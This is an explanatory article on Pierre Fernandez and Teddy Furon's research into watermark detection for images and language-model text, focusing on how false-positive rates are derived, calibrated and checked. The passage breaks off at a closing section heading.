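# Pierre Fernandez and Teddy Furon on watermark detection and false-positive rates

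## Why watermark detection needs very low false-positive rates

A digital watermark is a signal in an image, a recording or a text that people do not notice but a program can find with the right secret key. The key is a random value that determines which signal goes in and what the program looks for. Engineers began developing digital watermarks in the early 1990s, mainly to protect films, music and pictures from unauthorised copying. Research slowed in the 2010s but picked up again when image generators and large language models became popular, because a watermark is one way to tell that a machine made something.

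A watermark detector can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked items that the detector flags as watermarked; older papers call it the probability of false alarm. Much of Pierre Fernandez and Teddy Furon's joint work aims to make this rate very small and to determine it accurately.

Furon is a researcher at Inria, France's national computer science institute, in Rennes, and was publishing on watermark detection there by 2006. Fernandez started a doctorate in 2021, split between Inria and Meta's research laboratory FAIR, with Furon, Hervé Jégou and Matthijs Douze as advisers, and defended it in January 2025. Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), covers images, speech and text, and its stated contributions include tests with low false-positive rates for language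 models. Fernandez has been a research scientist at Meta since 2024. Fernandez's CV lists work that Meta has deployed in Facebook videos and the Instagram feed, and a role as technical advisor for the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Meta has since signed.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

A watermark detector starts from a null hypothesis: the assumption that the item under test does not carry this key's watermark. That covers a letter that somebody typed by hand. It also covers a chatbot's answer with another company's watermark in it, since Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, define the null hypothesis for text as no watermark or the wrong key. The detector computes a score from the item and the key, and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold. With $S$ for the score and $\tau$ for the threshold,

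$$\text{FPR} = P(S > \tau \mid \text{no watermark}), \qquad \text{TPR} = P(S > \tau \mid \text{watermark}).$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked items that the detector flags. Raising the threshold lowers both the TPR and the false-positive rate, so the detector makes fewer false flags but misses more watermarks.

The p-value of an item is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as high as the one observed. Suppose a key marks half of all words as favoured, and a watermarking model picks those words more often. Someone who has never seen the key will use favoured words about half the time, so a 200-word passage should contain around 100 of them. A passage with 120 has a p-value of about 0.003, and a passage with 134 has a p-value of about one in a million. A detector that flags only passages with 134 or more therefore has an FPR of about one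 in a million, provided the words behave like independent coin tosses. Repeated phrases break this assumption, and the real rate can then be far above the stated one. A test is calibrated if its measured FPR matches its stated rate.

In *A constructive and unifying framework for zero-bit watermarking*, Furon (2006) studied how to detect watermarks that carry no message and can only be present or absent, in images and other signals. He first fixed the highest tolerable false-positive rate and then derived the detection threshold from it. For a given score function, that threshold depends only on the scores of unwatermarked content. The strength of the watermark and any later attacks on it affect the true-positive rate but not the false-positive rate, so a designer can promise a false-positive rate before knowing how people will edit or crop the marked items. Furon then looked for the best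 pairing of embedder and detector. He assumed that a designer could find the threshold that gives the promised rate, which turned out to be the hard part in practice.

### The arithmetic of scale

How low the false-positive rate (FPR) has to be depends on how many clean items the detector checks. If a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% checks a million items, of which 1,000 are watermarked, it flags 900 of the watermarked items. The FPR determines how many of the 999,000 clean items it also flags.

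| FPR | Clean items flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 0.1% |

When clean items outnumber watermarked ones by 999 to 1, more than half of the flags from a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand are false. If half the items carried a watermark, about one in 900 of the same detector's flags would be false.

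So a p-value of one in a thousand does not mean there is one chance in a thousand that the flagged author is innocent. Calculating the probability of guilt from the p-value also requires the base rate, the share of watermarked items among all those checked, which the detector does not supply. Anthropic's announcement of its text watermark, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), says that a check with the key can yield a probability that Claude generated a text. This is possible only with an assumption about the base rate, which the announcement doesn't mention.

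Large platforms need even lower rates. Fernandez's thesis cites an estimate that people shared 3.2 billion images a day in 2020. If nearly all of them had no watermark, a detector with a false-positive rate of one in a million would wrongly flag about 3,200 images a day.

The harm a false positive does depends on how the watermark is used. In *Experimental assessment of the reliability for watermarking and fingerprinting schemes*, Cérou, Furon and Guyader (2008) described two cases from the film business. In one, a home recorder refuses to store any video with a copy-protection watermark, so a false positive makes it reject somebody's own holiday film. In the other, a studio hides a customer number in each copy it sells and reads the number off pirated copies, so an error can lead it to accuse an innocent customer. With text, the usual worry is that a student will be wrongly accused of cheating.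 Willison (2024) quoted a report on internal documents which said that 69% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in April 2023 believed cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations.

### Counting, formulas and simulation

One can estimate a detector's FPR by running it on clean items and counting the flags. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no flags on $n$ items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero flags in 10,000 clean items therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Certifying a rate below one in a million this way requires about three million clean items with no false flags, or about 4.7 million with one.

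That only gives an upper limit. Cérou and colleagues explained that estimating the rate by counting has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{pn}$, so measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes around 100 million items. They also described a DVD standard working group that wanted at most one false alarm in 400 hours of video. With the detector making a decision every ten seconds, that is a rate of roughly one in 100,000. An accurate check would have meant playing 40,000 hours of unwatermarked video through a real-time detector, which would take more than four years. None of the proposals the group received could guarantee the rate.

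Furon, Jégourel and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the probability of false alarm for a zero-bit watermarking technique*, pointed out that a designer whose watermark did badly in a robustness benchmark could always reply that it had a lower false-alarm rate than its rivals. Nobody could check rates below one in a million, and Furon and his colleagues blamed this for repeated failures to standardise watermarking.

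A formula for the false-positive rate (FPR), if one can be derived, removes the need to count false positives. Many detectors add up a large number of small measurements. Designers often assumed that the sum follows a bell curve and calculated the FPR from the curve's tail. Cérou and colleagues called this an "abusive resort to the Central Limit Theorem", because the approximation is good near the middle of the distribution but very bad far out in the tail, which determines a tiny FPR.

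Their 2009 example lets one see how bad. The detector takes 20 numbers from an image, treats them as an arrow in 20-dimensional space, and flags the image if the cosine of the angle between that arrow and a secret direction, ignoring its sign, exceeds 0.95. Furon and colleagues found an exact formula for this detector, which holds when the arrow of an unwatermarked image is equally likely to point anywhere:

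$$P_{fa} = 1 - I_{\tau^2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{L-1}{2}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of measurements and $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard software computes. For $L = 20$ and $\tau = 0.95$ the answer is $4.7 \times 10^{-11}$, or about one in 21 billion. A bell curve with the same mean and variance gives about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is too high by a factor of more than 400,000. In this case the mistake is on the safe side and costs only missed watermarks. If a score has heavier tails than the bell curve, the mistake goes the other way, and the detector flags more innocent items than its designers promised.

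Simulation of rare events sits between counting and formulas, and it was the main contribution of Furon's work with the statisticians Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader. The idea is to write one tiny probability as a product of large ones, each of them easy to estimate. In the 2009 version the procedure goes like this:

1. Generate several thousand random arrows that follow the statistics of unwatermarked content, and score them all.
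2. Set a provisional threshold at the median score, so that half of the arrows lie above it. Throw away the lower half and replace it with copies from the upper half.
3. Nudge every arrow slightly at random, in a way that leaves the overall statistics unchanged. Undo any nudge that takes an arrow back below the provisional threshold.
4. Find the new median and repeat until the provisional threshold passes the real one.

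Each round halves the probability. In the example above, it took about 34 halvings to reach 0.95, and $2^{-34}$ is $5.8 \times 10^{-11}$, which is the right order of magnitude. Counting the arrows above the real threshold at the end refines the estimate. Furon and colleagues ran the whole procedure 1,000 times with 12,800 arrows, using about 430,000 detector calls per run. Every estimate fell between $3.6$ and $6.0 \times 10^{-11}$. Plain counting would have needed more than two trillion trials for the same precision. The small remaining bias tends to overstate the FPR, which is better than understating it when the goal is to avoid false alarms.

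The procedure is limited by its first step, in which someone has to supply a statistical model of unwatermarked content. This test used synthetic random numbers instead of photographs, so its agreement with the formula shows only that the procedure computes the false-positive rate correctly for the model. Checking whether real images follow the model requires real images. Fernandez and Furon mostly rely on formulas in their later tests for images and text, so they also have to check those formulas against large samples of unwatermarked content.

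### Text watermarks in 2026

Until recently this mattered mostly to film studios and a few platforms, but it now concerns anyone who writes. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers that serve the European market to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-detectable form. Providers had until December 2 to bring older models into compliance, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

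Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini models since 2024, according to Bergmann (2026) in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*. Bergmann also counts about 190 signatories of the EU code, including Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of Google's method, and it applies the watermark worldwide. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists older models, back to Claude Opus 3. On October 5, OpenAI published *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations". OpenAI watermarks eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch the watermark on. There is less information about Meta. Sander and colleagues name Gemini, Claude and OpenAI as deployments, but say only that they released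 TextSeal, Meta's own text watermark.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act calls for marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as Tech Policy Press explains in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*. According to the law firm PLMJ, reliability in the code means that providers must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples, both from their own systems and from third parties. A provider that does this only by counting errors is subject to the $3/n$ limit. The code also treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable mechanisms and restricts access to specialists.

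Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, including regulators, the media and educational organisations. It warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", partly because Claude may only have translated or proofread somebody else's work. That problem would remain even with a false-positive rate of zero, because a low rate protects only people whose text never went through Claude. If a student writes an essay and has Claude translate it, the translation really does carry the watermark.

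OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and gives false positives as one reason for keeping it off the public web, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). In OpenAI's published results, which use a target FPR of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (a token is a word or piece of a word) and about 95% of 400-token ones. With an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 80%, it would flag 800 items correctly and 9,990 falsely among the million in the earlier example. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold for a working detector than for its published tests, but it would then catch fewer than 80% of the 200-token passages.

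## Tests for images

*Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (Fernandez, Sablayrolles, Furon and colleagues, 2021) hides a zero-bit watermark, one that is only present or absent, in the output of a neural network that was not trained for watermarking. Furon had done something similar in 2018 with Vedran Vukotić and Vivien Chappelier, using a network trained to sort images into labelled classes. The newer method uses a network trained without labels and adds random edits while it embeds the watermark. It uses the cosine formula that Furon and his colleagues tried in 2009, but on 2,048 numbers computed from real photographs instead of 20 synthetic ones.

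### The cone test

The method has five steps:

1. A network turns the image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The authors trained it with DINO, a method in which one copy of a network learns to match the output of another copy when the two receive different crops and recolourings of the same picture. As a result, the vector changes little when someone edits the image.
2. A linear transformation known as whitening shifts and rescales the vectors so that they average zero, every coordinate has the same variance and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The authors fitted it on 100,000 photographs. Without it, the vectors bunch together in one part of the space.
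3. The secret key is a random direction in this 2,048-dimensional space. A double cone surrounds it, containing every vector that lies within an angle $\theta$ of the key or of its exact opposite.
4. To watermark an image, the program applies a random rotation, crop, blur or resize, computes the vector, and changes the original pixels slightly so that the vector moves towards the inside of the cone. It does this 100 times (this is gradient descent on the pixels).
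5. The detector computes the whitened vector of the image under test and flags the image if the vector lies in the cone.

A cap on distortion keeps the changes hard to see. The authors usually set it at 40 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which higher values mean a closer match to the original. At 40 dB, a typical pixel changes by about 1% of the brightness range.

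Write $x$ for the whitened vector and $a$ for the key, scaled to length one. The detector flags the image if $|x^\top a| > \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$. The 2009 formula gives its false-positive rate, with $\cos\theta$ as the threshold and $d = 2048$ numbers instead of 20:

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right).$$

To prove this, we pick a random direction by drawing $d$ independent numbers $G_1, \dots, G_d$ from a bell curve and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. We then rotate the axes so that the other vector in the comparison lies along the first axis. The squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors is then $G_1^2 / (G_1^2 + \dots + G_d^2)$, which follows a beta distribution with parameters $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{d-1}{2}$. The FPR is the probability that this fraction exceeds $\cos^2\theta$.

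For an FPR of one in a million, the cosine threshold is only about 0.108, an angle of almost 84 degrees. Random vectors rarely fall inside even this wide a cone, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine is typically around $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.022, so 0.108 is nearly five standard deviations out. (With only 20 dimensions, the cosine would exceed 0.108 by chance about 64% of the time.) Very low FPRs are therefore easy to achieve. The embedder has to tilt the vector only about six degrees away from perpendicular, and lowering the FPR to one in a trillion raises the threshold only to about 0.157.

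Fernandez and colleagues set the false-positive rate to one in a million and ran the detector on clean images as a sanity check. It flagged none of 100,000 photographs from YFCC, a large and varied collection, and one of 1,281,167 from ImageNet, a standard set for training image classifiers. The YFCC result shows only, by the $3/n$ rule, that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, thirty times the stated rate. For ImageNet, the formula predicts 1.3 flags, and one flag is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate between about 2 in 100 million and 4 in a million. A detector with three times the stated rate would still produce one flag or none about 10% of the time. The check therefore rules out a large error in the stated rate, but not an error of a factor of two or three. Fernandez and colleagues had also trained the network on ImageNet, so it had already processed the images in the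 larger sample.

The share of watermarked images that the detector still caught after editing depended heavily on the network and on the photographs:

| Edit | YFCC, trained without labels | YFCC, trained with labels | CLIC, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation by 25 degrees | 97% | 54% | 100% |
| Crop keeping 50% of the area | 95% | 79% | 100% |
| Crop keeping 10% of the area | 39% | 6% | 98% |
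| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 81% | 20% | 97% |

CLIC is a set of 118 high-resolution professional photographs, and Fernandez and his co-authors attribute the better results there to the extra pixels, which can carry more of the watermark. The looser FPR may also have helped, though the tighter distortion limit works against it. According to the text of the paper, the YFCC figures are for an FPR of one in a million at 40 dB, and the CLIC figures are for one in a thousand at 42 dB. Fernandez reprints the same numbers in his thesis, but the caption there gives one in a thousand and 42 dB for the whole table. If the caption is right, the YFCC results are less impressive than they look, because the detection threshold was much easier to meet.

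### Random keys and random images

The authors define the FPR for a random key, "uniformly distributed" over all directions. If the key is drawn this way, without looking at the image, the formula is exact for any image, whether it is a holiday photo, a cartoon or a scanned receipt, and it needs no statistical model of photographs.

A company that runs a detector, by contrast, draws one key and uses it on millions of images. The formula then gives the right false-positive rate only if the vectors of clean images are spread uniformly over the sphere. This is why whitening matters for false positives as well as for embedding. The 2021 paper justifies whitening as a way of keeping vectors within reach of the cone, and Fernandez adds in the thesis that accurate false-positive rates require this uniform spread. Whitening doesn't guarantee it, because whitening centers the vectors and removes their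 correlations but can still leave them in clusters.

Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, set out the two ways of defining a false alarm. Furon is one of the four authors; Fernandez is not. Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector that the detector extracts from image $x$, $u$ for the key and $s$ for the score. With a fixed key and a random clean image $X$, the p-value is

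$$p_X = P\big(s(\phi(X), u) > s(\phi(x), u)\big).$$

With a fixed image and a random key $U$, it is

$$p_U = P\big(s(\phi(x), U) > s(\phi(x), u)\big).$$

The fixed-key version suits copy protection, where every player checks for the same key, and the random-key version suits cases where each customer gets their own key. The random-key version is usually more accurate because the designer knows exactly how the keys were drawn, while nobody knows the distribution of all images. Both versions give the same formula for the cone test, so it is easy to prove a false-positive rate for random keys and then quote it for a fixed one.

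Averaged over all keys, the false-positive rate is exactly what the formula gives, whatever the images look like, but the rate for a single key can be much higher. If one key in 10,000 had a rate of 1% and the others had a rate of zero, the average would still be one in a million. With that average, an honestly drawn key has at most a one in 10,000 chance of having a rate of 1% or more, and at most a one in 100 chance of having a rate of one in 10,000 or more.

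Gesny and colleagues found keys this bad in practice. They took three published decoders, including the one from Stable Signature (a 2023 watermark by Fernandez, Furon and others) without its whitening step, and ran each on a million clean images. With ten random keys, the measured rates matched the formula. They then chose the key that best matched the decoder's average output on clean images. The formula still gave one in a million, but the measured rate was around one in a hundred. After they whitened the decoders' outputs, the formula matched the measured rates for the bad key too, on two sets of a million images each, down to rates of about one in a million. They chose the bad key using only the average output, so they could have missed keys that are bad for other reasons, such as a cluster of similar photographs.

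The formula failed for some watermarks even when random keys favoured it. Tree-Ring, a watermark by other researchers, puts a pattern into the random noise from which an image generator starts. Its detector estimates that noise from the finished image, and its p-values rest on the assumption that the estimate looks like pure Gaussian noise when the image has no watermark. Gesny and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for real photographs, making the p-values abnormally low and causing too many false alarms. They could derive a sound p-value only by fixing the image and treating the key as random.

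### Counting matching bits

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, built the watermark into the image generator. They worked with latent diffusion models, which compose a picture in compressed form and then use a decoder network to turn it into pixels. They first trained an extractor that reads 48 bits from any image, then adjusted the decoder until the extractor read the same chosen 48-bit signature from every picture the decoder produced. The adjustment took about a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images. Because the decoder produces the watermark as part of the picture, someone who downloads the generator can't remove it by deleting a line of code, as they can when an ordinary open-source generator adds the watermark afterwards.

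The detector counts how many of the 48 extracted bits match the signature and flags the image if at least $\tau$ of them do. If the bits from a clean image behave like fair and independent coin tosses,

$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \sum_{k=\tau}^{48} \binom{48}{k} 2^{-48}.$$

A clean image should match about 24 bits. Chance produces 40 or more matches about 1.7 times in a million and 41 or more about 3 times in ten million, so 41, the published value, is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under one in a million. The printed formula is slightly wrong because it computes the probability of more than $\tau$ matches, although the detector also flags images with exactly $\tau$. Anyone who applied it literally would choose 40 and exceed the one-in-a-million limit. Fernandez's thesis gives the version that includes $\tau$.

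The same calculation applies to tracing an image to the customer whose model generated it. If a company gives each of $N$ customers a model with its own signature, the detector makes $N$ comparisons per image and the false-positive rate grows roughly $N$-fold. The threshold therefore rises to 44 for 1,000 customers and, by the formula above, to 46 for 100,000. With 100,000 customers, the detector identified the right one for 98% of unedited images, but for only 40% after a combined crop, brightness change and JPEG compression.

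A real extractor's bits do not behave like independent flips of a fair coin. According to the supplement to *The Stable Signature* (2023), one of the 48 bits came out as 1 on 95% of clean images, and many bits were correlated. The researchers tried to fix this by training the extractor differently and failed, so they whitened its output instead, much as in the cone test. The most biased bit then took its more common value 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the most biased of 48 simulated coins in a sample of the same size. They concluded that the bits were still "not perfectly i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) but close enough for the formula to work.

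To test this, they compared the formula with counts on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and ten random signatures. The two agreed almost perfectly at higher rates, but below one in a million the measured rate was slightly lower than the formula's. They took this as a sign that the formula is conservative. This is weak evidence, because at a threshold of 41 the formula predicts only about four flags in the whole experiment.

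The averaging is a bigger weakness. If a signature is chosen uniformly at random, the number of matches follows the coin-toss formula exactly, however biased the extractor is. An average over ten random signatures will therefore tend to match the formula even if a few signatures have much higher false-positive rates, as it did for the unwhitened decoders that Gesny and colleagues tested. The false-positive check also used photographs, whereas the 68% figure came from unwatermarked pictures made by the paper's own generator. A detector for AI-generated images will process plenty of pictures from other companies' generators, and the check did not directly measure the false-positive rate on those.

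Detection held up well under cropping. When Fernandez and colleagues kept only 10% of each image, about 95% of the bits still matched on average, or 45 to 46 out of 48. The detector caught about 90% of these crops at an FPR of one in a million and 84% at one in a billion. For comparison, they cite a leading detector that works without a watermark and catches half of all generated images at an FPR of around one in a hundred. They measured the true-positive rates but calculated the false-positive rates from the formula, and one in a billion is about a hundred times lower than any rate they checked. Meta quoted an even lower rate on its website, one in ten billion. Confirming that rate by counting would require some 30 billion clean images with none flagged.

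### Modern watermarks and Broken Arrows

At the same false-positive rate, newer watermarks don't always make better detection tests than older ones. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares two recent image watermarks with Broken Arrows, which Furon and Patrick Bas published in 2008. Broken Arrows also uses cones, but it computes its vector with a wavelet transform, a standard signal-processing tool, and then a secret projection into 128 dimensions. It pushes each image into the nearest of 50 cones, so its false-positive rate is at most 50 times that of a single cone.

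The recent methods were VideoSeal, by Fernandez and others, and TrustMark. Both normally carry a message of 100 bits or more. To turn them into cone tests, Gesny and Giboulot took the decoder's raw outputs, before it rounds them to bits, and whitened them. They set every detector to an FPR of one in a million, gave every watermark the same strength (42 dB) and attacked 200 photographs.

An attacker with full access to the detector could erase the modern watermarks with changes of around 60 dB, smaller than a single step in pixel brightness. Erasing Broken Arrows every time took changes of about 40 dB, roughly ten times as much per pixel, even when the attacker had the secret key. When the attacker could only submit images and see a yes or no, the gap was still nearly 15 dB. VideoSeal was the most robust of the three against compression and image generators that redraw the picture, but only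 slightly ahead of Broken Arrows. VideoSeal also did better against some attacks that visibly degrade the image.

The comparison tests only removal and leaves out crops and rotations, which modern methods usually handle well. Its 200 images were too few to measure false positives, so it relies on the formula and the earlier whitening experiments for those. Gesny and Giboulot also question the pursuit of ever smaller rates. They would rather have a guaranteed rate of one in a million under every kind of attack than $10^{-100}$ under a few kinds of image processing.

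Their security argument also applies to false positives. In many modern systems the extractor network is in effect the key, and once it is public, copying a watermark onto another image is trivial. Fernandez and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that an attacker with the extractor could frame a customer by putting that customer's signature into an ordinary photograph. The FPR formulas don't cover this case, because they assume that a clean image matches the key only by chance.

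## Exact tests for watermarked text

Fernandez, Chaffin, Furon and two colleagues showed in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) that the text watermark detectors of the time flagged far more unwatermarked text than their stated false-positive rates allowed. They replaced the bell-curve approximation behind those rates with exact formulas and changed which tokens count as evidence. The paper won the best student paper award at WIFS 2023, a workshop on information forensics and security.

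### The green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one at random, and repeats this for the next position. The two watermarks in the paper alter this draw using a random number generator seeded with the secret key and the few preceding tokens, called the context window. A detector that has the key can recreate the same random numbers from the text without running the model.

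Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced the green-list watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each position, the generator puts a random share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary on a green list. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies that token's sampling weight by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 when $\delta = 2$. With that setting, if a quarter of the vocabulary is green and many tokens are equally plausible, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to about 71%. If one token is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the model still writes it whether or not it is green. The detector's score is the number of green tokens.

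Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, proposed the Gumbel-max watermark while on leave at OpenAI, before the release of ChatGPT, as he recounts in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Here the generator produces a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the program picks the token with the largest

$$r_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. The likelier token gets $0.5^{1.25} = 0.42$ and the other gets $0.9^5 = 0.59$, so the program writes the less likely one. Over all possible keys, however, it picks each token exactly as often as the model would have. (The quantity $-\ln(r_v)/p_v$ follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_v$, and the smallest of several such quantities belongs to token $v$ with probability $p_v$.)

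The Gumbel-max detector looks up the number $r_t$ that the key gives to the token actually written at position $t$, and computes

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - r_t).$$

In clean text, each token adds 1 to the score on average. In watermarked text, the average rises as the token's probability falls. It is 1 for a token with probability 1, 1.5 for probability 1/2, and about 2.9 for probability 1/10. Neither watermark leaves much signal in highly predictable text, such as a famous quotation.

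### The Z-test on a million clean samples

Early detectors for both schemes used a Z-test, which measures how many standard deviations the score lies above its average for clean text. For the green list,

$$z = \frac{S - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The detector then computes the p-value from a normal distribution. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text if $z$ exceeded 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The central limit theorem justifies the normal approximation for long texts made of independent tokens, and the calculation needs only a mean and a variance.

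According to Fernandez and colleagues, earlier researchers had checked the false-positive rate on only about 500 clean texts. Even if a detector flagged none of 500 texts, the $3/n$ rule would establish only that the rate is below 0.6%, a limit 200 times the rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues stated.

Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages in several languages, each 256 tokens long. They tested every passage with ten keys, which gave a million results for each watermark and window length. The actual false-positive rates were much higher than the stated ones. The gap narrowed as the window grew, but the researchers estimated that reliable p-values would require a window much longer than eight tokens. A window that long makes the watermark fragile, because changing one token also changes the random numbers for every later token whose window contains it.

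*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reported that the Z-test's measured false-positive rate exceeds its theoretical one. Researchers have continued to use the test. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) kept the threshold of 4, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) standardises the green-token count in the same way.

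### Binomial and Gamma tails

The Z-test fails for two separate reasons: the bell curve has the wrong tail, and the tokens are not independent. Fernandez and colleagues corrected the tail first. If each token of a clean text is green with probability $\gamma$, independently of the others, the number of green tokens among $T$ follows a binomial distribution. The p-value of a text with $s$ green tokens is then

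$$P(S \geq s) = \sum_{k=s}^{T} \binom{T}{k}\gamma^k(1-\gamma)^{T-k} = I_\gamma(s,\, T-s+1),$$

where $I$ is the same incomplete beta function as in the cone test for images. (The 2023 paper writes $S > s$ on the left, although its formula on the right includes $s$. Fernandez corrected this in his thesis.)

In a text of 100 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green, chance gives about 25 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.33. If the detector finds 50, $z$ is 5.77, and the Z-test's normal approximation gives a p-value of 3.9 in a billion. The exact binomial formula gives 66 in a billion, about 17 times more. The approximation is poor because, when the green fraction is far from a half, the binomial distribution has a longer tail on one side, in this case above the average. With half the vocabulary green, the Z-test is nearly right. For 75 green tokens out of 100, it gives 2.9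 in ten million, and the exact p-value is 2.8 in ten million.

The error is larger for shorter texts. In the opening example of their paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues report 28 green tokens out of 36, where chance would give nine, and put the probability of this at about $6 \times 10^{-14}$. The binomial formula gives about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, more than 700 times higher. The difference wouldn't change anyone's verdict on this passage, but a detector that runs on billions of texts needs accurate probabilities.

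For the Gumbel-max watermark, each term $-\ln(1-r_t)$ in a clean text follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum of $T$ such terms follows a Gamma distribution, so

$$P(S \geq s) = \frac{\Gamma(T, s)}{\Gamma(T)},$$

where $\Gamma(T,s)$ is the upper incomplete gamma function. This distribution also has a long upper tail. A score of 150 on 100 tokens is five standard deviations above average, which the Z-test translates into 2.9 in ten million. The Gamma formula gives 5.9 in a million, about 20 times more.

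These formulas reduce the detector's power only slightly. To keep the false-positive rate below one in 100,000 on texts of 100 tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, the Z-test would flag texts with at least 44 green tokens and the exact test those with at least 46. The true false-positive rate at a threshold of 44 is about 2.7 in 100,000.

### Repeated text

Even with the exact formulas, the measured false-positive rates on Wikipedia were too high. One unwatermarked passage had a p-value of $10^{-21}$ under the green-list test with a window of two tokens. The passage listed insect species in the genus *Nesothrips*, so every line began with the same few tokens. A p-value that low requires more than 130 green tokens out of 256, compared with the 64 expected by chance.

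For a given key, a token is either always green after a particular window or never green after it. If the third piece of "Nesothrips" is green after the first two, it is green on every line, and the detector counts the same coincidence each time. Repetition leaves the average score over random keys unchanged but makes very high and very low scores much more common. A combination of window and token that occurs $m$ times contributes $m^2\gamma(1-\gamma)$ to the variance, whereas $m$ independent tokens would contribute only $m\gamma(1-\gamma)$.

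Suppose that in a text of 256 tokens, six combinations of window and token each occur 20 times. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, all six combinations are green for about one key in 4,100. If a quarter of the remaining 136 tokens are also green, the text has 154 green tokens. The binomial formula then gives a p-value of around $10^{-32}$, even though a count this high occurs with one key in a few thousand.

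Kirchenbauer and colleagues had noticed the problem. They warned that a human text that repeats "Barack Obama" many times could trigger the detector, and suggested ignoring repeated phrases. But according to Fernandez and colleagues, Kirchenbauer's team did not measure the effect of this remedy or use it in their further experiments.

Fernandez and colleagues compared two forms of deduplication. The first scores a token only if its context window is new. The second also accepts a repeated window if a different token follows it. They chose the second because it leaves more tokens to score and so catches more watermarked text. In the example above, it counts the six repeated combinations once each, which leaves 40 green tokens out of 142 and a p-value of about 0.2.

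With the exact formulas and deduplication, the measured false-positive rates matched the stated ones for every window length tested except zero. With an empty window, the same green list applies at every position in every text, and the detector still flagged slightly too many clean passages. A likely reason is that some tokens, such as commas and "the", occur in almost every English text. A key that happens to put many of them on its green list raises the scores of all these texts, and ten keys are too few for these chance differences to average out.

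A milder version of this can happen with any window, because common phrases also recur across texts. Like the cone formula, these formulas assume a randomly drawn key, so if a company keeps one key for years, its false-positive rate depends on the scores that key gives common phrases. The published curves combine all ten keys, so they don't show how much the rate can vary for a single key.

Fernandez and colleagues wrote that their tests give "close-to-perfect control" of the false-positive rate, even below one in a million. A million tests cannot confirm that, since even zero flags would show only that the rate is below about three in a million. The million results also came from 100,000 passages, so they cover fewer kinds of text than a million separate passages would, as in the later check of Meta's *TextSeal* (2026). For lower rates, the claim rests on the formula and on the assumption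 that different combinations of window and token give independent random numbers. The paper calls for a cryptographic hash function to produce these numbers, but Fernandez describes a simpler function in his thesis. For each token in the window, it multiplies a running total by the key, adds the token's number, and keeps the remainder after division by $2^{64}-1$. The Wikipedia results suggest that this is random enough at ordinary false-positive rates, but they give almost no information about extremely low ones.

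### Detection at one in 100,000

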